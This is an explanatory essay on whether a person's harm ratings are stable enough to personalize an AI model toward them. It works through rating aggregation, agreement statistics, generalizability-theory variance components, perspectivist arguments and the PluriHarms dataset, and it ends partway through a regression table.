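# Are individual judgments of harm stable enough to personalize an AI model toward?

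## What a harm rating is and what personalizing toward it would mean

A harm rating is a person's recorded judgment of how harmful or offensive a text is. The text may be a social media post, a request to an AI model, or the model's reply. Developers collect many such ratings to teach models what to refuse and to check whether the models have learned it. Since people disagree about harm, developers usually combine many people's ratings of a text into one and apply it to every user. Some researchers propose personalizing the model instead, by fitting its behavior to each user's own judgments.

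In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gave 100 raters in the United States 150 requests, most of them borderline. The raters were told to imagine that an AI assistant gives a helpful and accurate answer to each request, and then to score the harm from 0 to 100. One of the requests with the widest spread of scores was for the tools or objects that the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A rater who pictures a nursing student writing an essay might give it a low score, while one who pictures a person in distress might give it a high score. Suppose a model serves a user who gave this request a 20. Should it answer more freely than it would for a user who gave it an 85? There is a case for doing so if the 20 reflects something lasting about the user, but if the same user would have entered 70 the following week, the model would be adapting to chance variation.

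The request in this example is an item, which can be any text, prompt or model reply that people judge. Each of the 100 people is a rater, and a user who rates what a finished product shows them is also a rater. An occasion is one sitting of rating, and the same person can judge the same item on several occasions. Context means the circumstances an investigator can vary on purpose, such as the wording of an item, the order of the items, the language or the setting.

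### How researchers collect and merge ratings

The simplest format has two labels, such as "safe" and "harmful" or, for social media posts, "offensive" and "not offensive." Other formats let raters express uncertainty. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels for requests to an AI model: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. The 0 to 100 scale of Li and colleagues allows finer distinctions. It gives a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and one about trafficking children as the example for 100, and raters use their own values to place everything in between.

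A pairwise choice does away with the scale. The rater sees two replies to one request and picks the better. This is the usual format in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method of training chat models on people's judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its stages: people compare replies, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the chat model so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gives the standard quantity that the reward model has to make small, averaged over all pairs:

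loss = −log σ(R(preferred reply) − R(rejected reply))

Here R is the score the reward model gives a reply, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a rater who finds nearly everything harmful and one who finds almost nothing harmful can make identical choices and be indistinguishable in the data. For harmlessness, the same paper adds a safety label of −1 or +1 for each reply, so that the model also learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content.

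Developers normally reduce several people's answers to a consensus rating, which is the average on a numerical scale or the majority answer among labels. Scores of 10, 50 and 90 have the same average as three scores of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers often drop the items on which raters disagree most, or give them less weight. Some teams reach a consensus through discussion. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a detector of unsafe reasoning in AI models, three safety experts separately labeled 50 samples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, then discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed.

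Merging can also happen within the scale. Ferrao and colleagues combined their four options into two, safe and harmful, before training anything. Their raters mostly disagreed by a single step and on the same side of the line. But after the merge, a rater who moves just one step, from uncertain safe to uncertain harmful, switches to the opposite label. The new labels matched the requests' existing labels from an older dataset only 72% of the time. Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult requests, so the figure would be higher for ordinary ones, but on hard cases even a consensus label depends a good deal on who did the labeling and how.

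Once fixed, the labels serve as an answer key. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests a filter that checks a model's reply while the model is still writing it. The test uses six English collections with 12,347 replies in all, each with a single label, safe or unsafe. The paper applies one decision rule throughout and reports that tuning the rule separately for each collection would have inflated the overall score by about three points. Part of that gap may exist because the line between safe and unsafe differs across collections. The test still counts each of the filter's verdicts as right or wrong.

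Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where people disagree. Personalization drops the pooling but depends more on the first two assumptions, because one person's stray answers no longer cancel out against other people's.

### Fitting a model to one user

A personalized system collects information about the user, such as ratings, complaints about particular items, or traits like age. It uses this information to infer a profile, which changes what the model filters out, refuses or says.

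Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a filter for hateful content that works this way. Its profile holds a threshold for each of ten aspects of content, among them insult, violence and dehumanization, and a new user starts from the population median. Language models in the roles of a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist score how severe an item is on these aspects. When the user flags an item that scores below the current threshold, the system lowers the threshold:

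new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × severity

The same formula raises the threshold when the user lets an item pass that scores more than 0.1 above it. The weight α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 by the time the user has seen 100 items. If a new user's threshold for insult is 0.50 and they flag a mild insult with a severity of 0.30, the threshold immediately drops to about 0.44. The rule updates the threshold for every aspect, so the same flag also lowers the threshold for violence, even if the insult contained no violence.

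The system relies more on the profile as the user gives more answers, and relies on it fully at 100, a number Gajewska and colleagues chose because results settled at about that point in their internal tests. Because only the number of answers counts, and not their consistency, the system would rely equally on the profiles of a user who flagged items at random and one who flagged the same things every time, if both had given the same number of answers. Gajewska and colleagues expect preferences to shift with mood and circumstance, and they let the thresholds change too, but the update rule cannot distinguish a change of mind from a mistake.

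Other designs require less from the user. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) let people block or unblock a kind of content by giving a general-purpose model a single example or definition, with no retraining. Li and colleagues show a model one person's past ratings, or a written summary of the values those ratings suggest. A system can also personalize by traits. *SafeCRS* (2026), a conversational recommender, takes account of a user's age, culture or history of trauma, since a horror film or a non-halal dish may suit one person and not another. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models against standards that depend on the user's profile in this way, and found that the models failed to respect them. Traits like age and faith do not change over a few days, so systems that use them avoid part of the stability problem,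 but they still have to guess from those traits what a particular person would find harmful.

Products in use in late 2026 personalize much more coarsely. Adults can turn ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting on or off, according to OpenAI's help pages. A stricter version for teenagers followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system places users in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. The added protections cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. OpenAI has also described limits for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. These cover viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, and the parent can switch them off.

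Loosening restrictions has been harder. OpenAI dropped its plan to offer erotica to verified adults in March, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), amid worries that included an error rate of more than 10% in estimating users' ages. All these settings depend on age or a switch, and none that OpenAI describes here learns from a user's verdicts on single items. With a switch, the user makes one choice about a broad category of content, which could suit someone whose overall strictness is steady even if their verdicts on particular items are not.

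### Lasting differences and passing ones

Fitting a model to a user's ratings makes sense only if the user would give much the same ratings on another day, or if the same thing were worded differently. Researchers usually report agreement between raters, which is how often, or how closely, different people's ratings of the same item match. Checking whether a user's ratings are stable also requires measuring how often, or how closely, one rater repeats their own earlier rating of the same item. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, call this intra-annotator agreement; others call it test-retest agreement. The invented answers below, from two raters who judge four items twice, show how the two measures can differ.

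| Item | Ana, first occasion | Ana, two weeks later | Ben, first occasion | Ben, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | safe | safe | harmful | safe |

At the first sitting, Ana and Ben agree on items 1 and 3 and differ on items 2 and 4, so their agreement is 50%. That sitting alone gives no reason to treat the two differences differently. Two weeks later, they still differ on item 2, but Ben has changed his answer on item 4 to match Ana's. Ana gives the same answer both times on all four items, and Ben does so on three. A model personalized to Ben's answers from the first sitting would match his later answer on item 2 but not on item 4.

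Raw percentages flatter raters, because people who choose between two labels will often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. In the first sitting, Ana and Ben each call half the items harmful. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would match half the time (0.5 × 0.5 for harmful, plus 0.5 × 0.5 for safe). Ana and Ben's observed agreement is also 0.5, so their kappa is 0, no better than chance. Between Ben's two sittings, observed agreement is 0.75 and chance agreement is again 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0.5. Ana's kappa with herself is 1, the maximum.

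Ferrao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.55 between raters on their difficult requests, after merging the answers into two labels. *GuardTrace-VL* reports 0.74 for its three experts on items where all three had at first voted differently. That figure must describe their votes after discussion, since three different votes on every item would mean no agreement. Neither result shows whether a rater would give the same answer two weeks later.

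Abercrombie and colleagues propose considering people's agreement with one another together with their agreement with themselves. If people disagree with one another but each gives the same rating when asked again, their ratings probably reflect varied perspectives that may be equally valid. If their own ratings also change, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labeling was poor. The idea is plausible, but their small experiment did not confirm it. Two experts sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and their sorting was not significantly related to either kind of agreement. Few researchers collect the data needed to try again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported people's agreement with themselves, though many of the others had no need to measure it.

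When two users rate the same items differently today, the difference may be lasting, or each might answer differently tomorrow. The question is how much of the difference would remain if both rated the same items again, on another occasion or in a context that shouldn't affect their judgments. A further question is whether the remaining difference is about particular items or only about how strict each user is in general.

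Li and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that people hold different values. On that view, a rating expresses a stable perspective that a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that many ratings are not settled preferences, because people respond to questions on which they have no opinion or form a judgment on the spot. They say developers should check for a stable preference before personalizing toward it. It may also be that what is stable is mostly a person's general tendency to rate everything as more or less harmful than others do. Personalizing would then require measuring how strict the user is, and a model could learn little more from the particular items the user flagged.

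## How a rating is split into person, item, occasion and context

Suppose most people give a request a harm score of about 62, and one user gives it 20. The gap of 42 points may come from the user's leniency toward everything, from their view of this particular request, or from a mood that will be gone tomorrow. Nobody can tell from a single score. With many scores from many people, however, researchers can estimate how much each source usually contributes. They treat every rating as a sum:

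rating = grand mean + item + person + person-by-item + person-by-occasion + residual

The grand mean is the average over all raters and items, and each of the other terms moves a rating up or down from there. The item term is how much more or less harmful people in general find this item than the average one. The person term is the rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. The person-by-item term is the rater's personal pattern across items. For example, a rater who is lenient about most things may still score jokes about suicide far higher than their leniency would predict. The person-by-occasion term shifts all of a rater's scores at one sitting, as when a tired rater marks everything a little higher. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of a misread word or an association that came to mind only once.

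The user's rating of 20 might break down like this. The grand mean is 50, and the request adds 12 points because it is worse than average. The user's general leaning subtracts 10, and their personal pattern subtracts another 18, perhaps because they picture a nursing student asking. That makes 34. The day's mood subtracts 3 more and the residual subtracts 11, which gives 20. If the user rated the request again next week, the 34 would stay the same, but the mood and residual would be different.

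Researchers cannot observe these parts for any one rating, but they can estimate the variance of each part, which is its average squared size over many people and items. The model assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. The figures below are invented, for a scale from 0 to 100.

| Term | Variance | Share of total | Does it come back on another occasion? |
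|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 300 | 33% | Yes, and it is the same for everyone |
| Person | 150 | 17% | Yes |
| Person-by-item | 180 | 20% | Yes |
| Person-by-occasion | 20 | 2% | No |
| Residual | 250 | 28% | No |
| Total | 900 | 100% | |

The stable individual share is the person and person-by-item variance together, 330/900 or 37%. The unstable share is 270/900, or 30%.

Personalization concerns the differences between people who judge the same item. Every term except the item term contributes to these differences, so their variance is 600. Of that variance, 330 (55%) would remain on another occasion. If the consensus score for an item is 62 and a user gave it 20, the best prediction of that user's next score for the item is therefore 62 − 0.55 × 42, or about 39. A system that treated the whole gap as stable would predict 20 again.

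### How researchers estimate the parts

Two ratings rise and fall together only because of the terms they share. Covariance measures how much they do so, and dividing it by the total variance gives a correlation. The covariances in the invented example are as follows.

| What the two ratings share | Terms in common | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | item | 300 | 0.33 |
| The rater | person | 150 | 0.17 |
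| The rater and the occasion | person, person-by-occasion | 170 | 0.19 |
| The rater and the item | item, person, person-by-item | 630 | 0.70 |

An analyst can work out the parts from the covariances. The first row gives the item variance, 300, and the second gives the person variance, 150. The third row is higher than the second by 20, which is the person-by-occasion variance. Subtracting 300 and 150 from the 630 in the last row leaves 180 for the personal pattern. The remaining 250 of the total of 900 is the residual.

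The correlation of 0.33 measures agreement between raters, and the 0.70 measures raters' agreement with themselves across occasions. Both pool all raters and items. Many studies instead calculate a correlation for each rater, or each pair of raters, and average the results. This removes each rater's general leaning, because adding a constant to all of someone's scores does not change a correlation. The same example would then give 300/730 = 0.41 between raters and 480/730 = 0.66 between occasions. Either way, high agreement with oneself is weak evidence of a personal pattern, because nearly half of the 630 is item variance, and people would repeat their ratings even if they all held the same opinions.

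Real data have gaps, since few raters see every item. Analysts therefore usually fit a mixed model with crossed random effects. A random effect treats the raters in a study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much such people vary. Raters and items are "crossed" because each rater judges many items and each item has many raters, whereas a pupil sits in only one class. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the model above takes one line:

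rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:item) + (1 | rater:occasion)

Each bracketed term stands for one variance component, and the software adds the residual. An older procedure, analysis of variance, estimates the components by subtraction, so the estimate for a small component can be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets such estimates to zero, which is the usual convention.

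Ratings that are labels, like "safe" and "harmful," need one more step. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to labeling training data. In this version, the terms add up to a hidden propensity, which a curve converts into the probability of a given answer.

Leaving out the person term can produce false findings. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed about 13,000 ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments. An earlier analysis, which included a random effect for items but not for raters, had found that age and race predicted the scores. Raters aged 25 to 29, for example, scored comments 0.30 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison group. When Maurer and colleagues added a random effect for raters, the estimate stayed the same, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16 and it was no longer statistically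 significant. The other demographic effects also lost significance. The earlier analysis had in effect treated the 13,000 ratings as independent evidence about age and race, although they came from only 262 people.

### Why one rating per person and item is not enough

In most collections of harm ratings, each person rates each item once, so the last row of the covariance table is missing. An analyst can still find the item variance of 300 and the total of 900. The person variance comes out as 170, which includes the effect of the day's mood because all of a person's ratings come from the same sitting. The remaining 430 combines the personal pattern (180) and the residual (250), which the analyst cannot separate, as with Ana and Ben's first sitting.

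So in a single-session study, 67% of the variance (600/900) would appear to come from individuals, when only 37% (330/900) is stable. This matters for personalization because it makes users look much more distinctive than they are.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not separate an interaction from error. The essay-scoring study had 14,400 scores, but only one for each combination of writer, task and the two components of the scoring software. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* therefore treats the interaction of all four as residual. For the simplest design, in which each person does each task once, *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* likewise uses a single term for the person-by-task interaction and all remaining error.

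The popular vocabulary of "noise" can hide this difficulty. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on the same case. The book distinguishes level noise (some judges are harsher overall), pattern noise (judges rank the cases differently) and occasion noise (the same judge varies from day to day). In Sibony and Sunstein's account, pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes. But as *Precision in the Face of Noise* summarizes the book's arithmetic, total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and occasion noise is part of pattern noise. In the single-session version of the invented example, pattern noise squared would be 430, and reading all of it as values would overstate the personal pattern more than twofold.

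Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, ran into this problem with labels for testing AI models. Each annotator gave at most one label per question, and they acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to separate from the rest. Their first measure of pattern noise is the spread of the questions' average labels, which actually measures the item term. As they point out, this measure is 0.49 rather than zero when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. They replace it with a measure of how much the level of disagreement among annotators varies from question to question. That measure would be zero if annotators split evenly on every question, even though disagreement would then be at its greatest. Neither measure isolates a personal pattern, and no measure could do so fully with only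 one label per annotator on each question.

Single ratings can still reveal part of the pattern if that part is linked to something known about the raters. Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters of another dataset into two random halves and looked for effects of raters' traits, features of the text, and combinations of the two. About half of the effects that passed their statistical filter passed it in both halves. An effect that recurs in a separate group of people is unlikely to be chance, which suggests that some personal patterns are real, such as a stronger reaction to certain slurs among people with a certain background. The analysis does not show how much of the variance these patterns account for, and it misses any conviction unrelated to a recorded trait.

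Repeated ratings are the direct remedy, but Chew and colleagues note that datasets with the necessary structure are rare. If the second rating comes in the same sitting, the day's mood stays in the person term, and raters may remember their first answer. The two rounds in the dataset Chew and colleagues used were two months apart, but the annotators' task had changed. Four annotators first judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. They later decided whether the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, were valid. In one analysis, an error is counted whenever annotators reject their own earlier label. The error rate differs widely between annotators and hardly at all between items, which Chew and colleagues interpret as a sign of stable individual tendencies. But the differences between annotators show only that some of the four were less consistent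 than others, not that each had a steady view.

### Shared and private taste

The variance model comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Classical test theory divides a test score into a true score and error. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* explains that generalizability theory divides the error further among sources such as the questions, the raters and the occasions.

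In 2006 Johannes Hönekopp used the theory to study how far people agree about which faces are attractive. He had people rate faces twice and compared the variance due to shared taste with the variance due to private taste. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied his method to 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks. Ninety-five women rated all of them on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. About half the women were told to follow their own taste, and the variance in that group's ratings split as follows.

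| Share of variance | Faces | Abstract artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Person | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Person-by-item | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Person-by-occasion | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Residual and other | 18.6% | 23.2% |

For the artworks, the personal pattern was the largest component, and it lasted a week. Personalization would need a similar result for harm, but judgments of harm may behave differently from liking a picture. The person-by-occasion term was tiny in both columns, meaning that the women's overall generosity hardly changed between sessions. Most of the instability was in single ratings.

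Hönekopp summarized such results in two "beholder indices," which give the private part of the stable variance:

b1 = person-by-item / (person-by-item + item)

b2 = (person-by-item + person) / (person-by-item + person + item)

Leder and colleagues found a b1 of 0.36 and a b2 of 0.44 for faces, and a b1 of 0.74 and a b2 of 0.79 for artworks. For the invented harm ratings, b1 is 180/480 = 0.38 and b2 is 330/630 = 0.52.

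The indices differ because researchers disagree about the person term. If one rater's scores are all 15 points below another's, the first rater may find everything less harmful, or the two may see the items alike but the first saves the top of the scale for atrocities. b2 includes the gap as part of the person's taste, while b1 leaves it out as a habit of using the scale. Leder and colleagues report both indices without choosing between them. In the invented example, the choice changes the conclusion, because shared judgment outweighs private judgment under b1 but falls just short of it under b2.

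The type of response gives some indication of whether differences between people come from how they use the scale. A harsh judge in Sibony and Sunstein's example hands down more years in prison, which no one would attribute to scale use. Nor would they for users who keep asking a model to filter out more, since those users are affected by the result. For a paid rater, giving a score of 40 instead of 55 has no consequences, so scale use is harder to rule out. Examples that fix the ends of the scale, like those Li and colleagues gave their raters, should reduce the problem, but people can still space out the middle differently. Pairwise choices can't resolve the question because they remove the person term.

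Both indices also depend on which items the researchers choose. Leder and colleagues selected images that varied widely in appeal, because Hönekopp had warned that a uniform set could make taste seem more private than it is. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, found a b1 of 0.31 for the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, compared with Hönekopp's 0.49. They suggest that their b1 was lower because their faces covered a wider range of ages and their student raters agreed that older faces were less attractive.

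Researchers who study disagreement about harm often pick borderline requests, which makes the items more alike. If the item variance in the invented example were 100 instead of 300, b1 would rise from 0.38 to 0.64 and the stable individual share from 37% to 47%, with no change in the people. A large individual share on borderline items is therefore weak evidence about the full range of requests a user makes, most of which nearly everyone would judge alike.

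Both indices leave out the unstable part of the variance. If the residual variance in the example doubled to 500, b1 and b2 would stay the same, but the stable individual share would fall to 29%. A high beholder index therefore means that the stable part of the judgments is mostly private, but that part may be small.

### Measuring the reliability of a score

The generalizability coefficient brings the unstable part back in. It is the share of the variance in a score that reflects stable differences of the kind one wants to measure:

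coefficient = wanted variance / (wanted variance + error variance)

The wanted variance depends on the purpose. A developer who needs a consensus rating wants to know how items differ, so the personal pattern counts as error along with the residual. Averaging over n raters divides this error by n, so the coefficient in the invented example is 300/(300 + 430/n). A developer who wants to know a user's general leaning treats the person variance as the signal. If the user rates n items at one sitting, the coefficient is 150/(150 + 20 + 430/n), or 0.84 for 50 items. For a user's view of one particular item, relative to the consensus, the wanted variance is 330 and the coefficient for a single rating is the 0.55 found earlier. The instability of a user's ratings also limits how accurately any model can predict them.

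*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows that whether a variance component counts as signal or error depends on what the ratings are for. Three annotators rated emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences. Differences between annotators made up 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and annotators' reactions to particular sentences another 22.9%. The benchmark was meant to compare the language models, and for that purpose neither component is signal or error. Every annotator rated every model on the same sentences, so a harsh annotator lowers all the models' scores alike. Error arises only when particular models do better with particular annotators or on particular sentences. The models accounted for just 0.7% of the total variation, so even that error was enough to hold the coefficient to 0.34. Claude 3 Haiku finishes first or last depending on which annotator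 is left out. Someone building a personalized system would look for signal in the two components that this coefficient leaves out, but would first have to check that they are stable over time.

Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of a consensus rating, though researchers often cite it as evidence that raters agree. It was designed for tests, where adding questions makes the total score more reliable. In rating studies, raters take the place of questions, so adding raters raises alpha. In the invented example, any two raters correlate at only 0.41, but alpha is 0.87 with 10 raters and 0.99 with 100.

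A high alpha means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same population, would arrive at nearly the same average. That is a good reason to trust the average as a measure of the consensus, but many individual users may still disagree with it. Kramer and colleagues cite Hönekopp's calculation that 80 raters whose scores correlate at 0.10 would reach an alpha of 0.90. In the study of abstract art, alpha was 0.92 although pairs of raters correlated at about 0.2. Kramer and colleagues also asked ten people how much strangers' faces looked like their own mother or father, a question with no common answer, and alpha was still 0.48.

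Alpha is also unaffected by raters' general leanings, because it depends only on the order in which they place the items. *Beyond classical metrics* distinguishes this kind of coefficient from the stricter dependability coefficient, which counts every source of variance that moves a score. For one rater in the invented example, the order-based coefficient is 300/730 = 0.41 and the dependability coefficient is 300/900 = 0.33. The order-based coefficient is enough for ranking replies from least to most harmful. The dependability coefficient is the relevant one if a model refuses everything that scores above 60, because a lenient rater and a strict rater who rank the items identically would lead it to refuse different requests.

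### Adding context

So far, every rating of an item has used the same wording, language and setting. To learn whether a judgment survives a change in one of these, an investigator varies it on purpose and adds a context term with its interactions. *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* gives the general equation, with country as the context. Adapted to harm ratings, and leaving occasions aside for the moment, it is:

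rating = grand mean + item + person + context + person-by-item + item-by-context + person-by-context + residual

The context term is a shift in everyone's scores for all items, as when people judge more severely at work than at home. An item-by-context effect occurs when a new wording makes one request sound worse to everybody. A person-by-context effect occurs when, for example, a bilingual rater is stricter in Spanish than in English. The residual now includes the three-way interaction, in which one person objects to one request only when it is phrased a certain way.

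Context can undermine personalization even if users rate the same request identically every week. Suppose the raters in the invented example also score a reworded version of each request on another day. The covariance between a rater's two scores for an item was 630 with the same wording and is 540 with the new wording, so 90 of the variance was tied to the wording. Suppose also that the covariance between different raters falls from 300 to 270. Then 30 of the 90 is shared by all raters, and the other 60 is individual. Of the 330 that looked like stable individual judgment (630 − 300), only 270 (540 − 270) would carry over to a reworded request.

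This calculation needs repeated ratings of both the old wording and the new. If each person sees each version only once, a changed answer may be due to the wording or to ordinary inconsistency. The number of terms also roughly doubles with each new factor. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has five factors, including the patient, the rating model, the prompt template and the answer format, and these produce 31 separate effects. With only one score for each combination, the five-way interaction still can't be separated from error.

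Translating an item may also change it. The stroke study treated each country's questions as a separate set because they had been translated into different languages. An analyst who does this with harm ratings cannot tell whether an insult is milder in general or only became milder in translation. To separate the two, the analyst has to assume that both versions mean the same thing, which is hardest to defend for the slurs and innuendo that people disagree about most.

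## The view that disagreement reflects stable perspectives

Many researchers who study how people label text believe that harm ratings differ because people have different experiences and values. They want developers to stop averaging these differences away, and some want models to follow each user's own judgment. Supporters call this position perspectivism.

The view that disagreement reflects stable perspectives challenges an older assumption that every item has one correct label and that a rater who chooses a different one has made a mistake. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method estimates the unknown correct labels and each rater's error rate together, so it rates someone who often disagrees with the others as unreliable. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces the move away from the assumption of a single correct label. Aroyo and Welty questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced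 labels have a single truth behind them, and Cabitza and colleagues formally stated perspectivism in 2023.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied a task that seems to have right answers, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and showed that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. This is evidence against the idea that each item has a single correct label and a few careless raters cause the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that each rater has a fixed view, because a 60–40 split would also persist if every rater were undecided and chose one label 60% of the time.

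### The case against a single label

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that developers confuse two meanings of "bias." A rater whose labels lie far from the average is statistically biased, and developers often infer that the rater is also prejudiced or careless. But the rater may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgment. Xu and Jurgens mention a study in which community insiders labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Fleisig and colleagues consider such lived experience a form of expertise.

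Majority labels discard this expertise whenever those who have it are outnumbered. Suppose 10 of every 100 raters recognize a coded insult and the other 90 read it as harmless. The majority label will be "safe," and hiring more raters from the same population will only make the developer more confident in it. A model trained on that label will let the insult through for everyone, including the people it targets. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

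The argument applies where developers want raters' opinions. If a developer writes a policy and asks raters to apply it, some departures from it are errors. Even for opinions, Fleisig and colleagues do not present personalization as the obvious remedy. It could reinforce misinformation that a user already believes. A developer could instead give more weight to the opinions of the people a decision affects, or train a model to predict the whole spread of answers.

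Other perspectivists model each annotator separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) does this for moral judgments of texts and reports that such models often perform as well as models trained on majority labels, and sometimes better. It also notes that predictions for individual annotators vary a lot when they have labeled few items.

### Raters' identities and beliefs

If harm ratings express a person's background and values, they should be related to both. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

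The participants' beliefs predicted which kinds of posts they objected to. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), but were slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (0.09). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm found the anti-Black posts more offensive (0.45), and those with more traditional values found the vulgar posts more offensive (0.25). A general tendency to give high or low ratings cannot explain this pattern, because it would shift a person's ratings of all the posts in the same direction.

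Race mattered less than these beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English.

Probably the best indirect argument for stability is that beliefs about race or tradition usually change slowly, so ratings that follow from them should too. But Sap and colleagues measured beliefs and ratings in the same session, and people may have tried to make their answers consistent. The correlations also use each person's average rating over five posts, which is more stable than their rating of any single post.

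In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues looked for similar differences in a much larger set of 25,500 news comments. They collected five ratings per comment from each of three groups: African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither. The overall differences were small and varied in direction. The odds that control raters would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of LGBTQ raters, and did not differ significantly from those of African American raters. Control raters were less likely than African American raters to see threats, but slightly more likely to see insults.

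The groups differed more on some comments. On about 12% of comments, the African American group's average toxicity score differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was similar. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. This fits the idea that experience matters most when a comment concerns one's own community. But each group had only five raters, so two unusual answers can produce a one-point gap, and such answers may be more common on sensitive topics regardless of who is rating.

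A person's demographics are an imperfect guide to their judgments. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement about hate speech well. In another study, people's social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal with prediction. These findings are a reason to ask users for their judgments rather than infer them from demographics.

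### PluriHarms

The PluriHarms dataset of Li and colleagues is the most direct attempt to apply this view to AI safety. In it, 100 people each scored the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Earlier safety datasets contained mostly clear cases, so Li and colleagues collected borderline ones. They started with 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from benign (level 0.0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1.0). For example, the most benign version about locks is a question about how a pin tumbler lock works, and the most harmful is a request for a fast, quiet way to open someone's front door without leaving a trace.

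This produced 62,612 requests. Other models tagged each request with the harmful actions and effects it might involve and the human values at stake. A search algorithm then picked 150 requests that covered these tags evenly but came mostly from the middle of the harm range. The target was 64% at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2% at the two extremes.

The raters saw the requests in random order. They did this in a single task, which took a median of 65 minutes and included questionnaires on morals, values, empathy and familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues excluded eight further participants who failed attention checks. The remaining raters understood the scale, since on the check requests they gave an average of 92 to three plainly harmful ones and 7 to three plainly benign ones.

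Raters agreed much less on the borderline requests. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that three raters scored a question about how circuses now treat elephants at 3, 1 and 0. But the same three gave 37, 69 and 24 to a question about which household or natural items in rural areas could be dangerous if misused. Scores for a request about covertly favoring job applicants from prestigious universities covered the whole range and averaged 51.

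Li and colleagues used regressions to find what predicts the scores. R² is the share of variance that a set of predictors accounts for.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the request (harm level, actions, effects, values) | 0.273 |
| Traits of the rater | 0.023 |
| Traits of the rater and combinations of traits | 0.069 |

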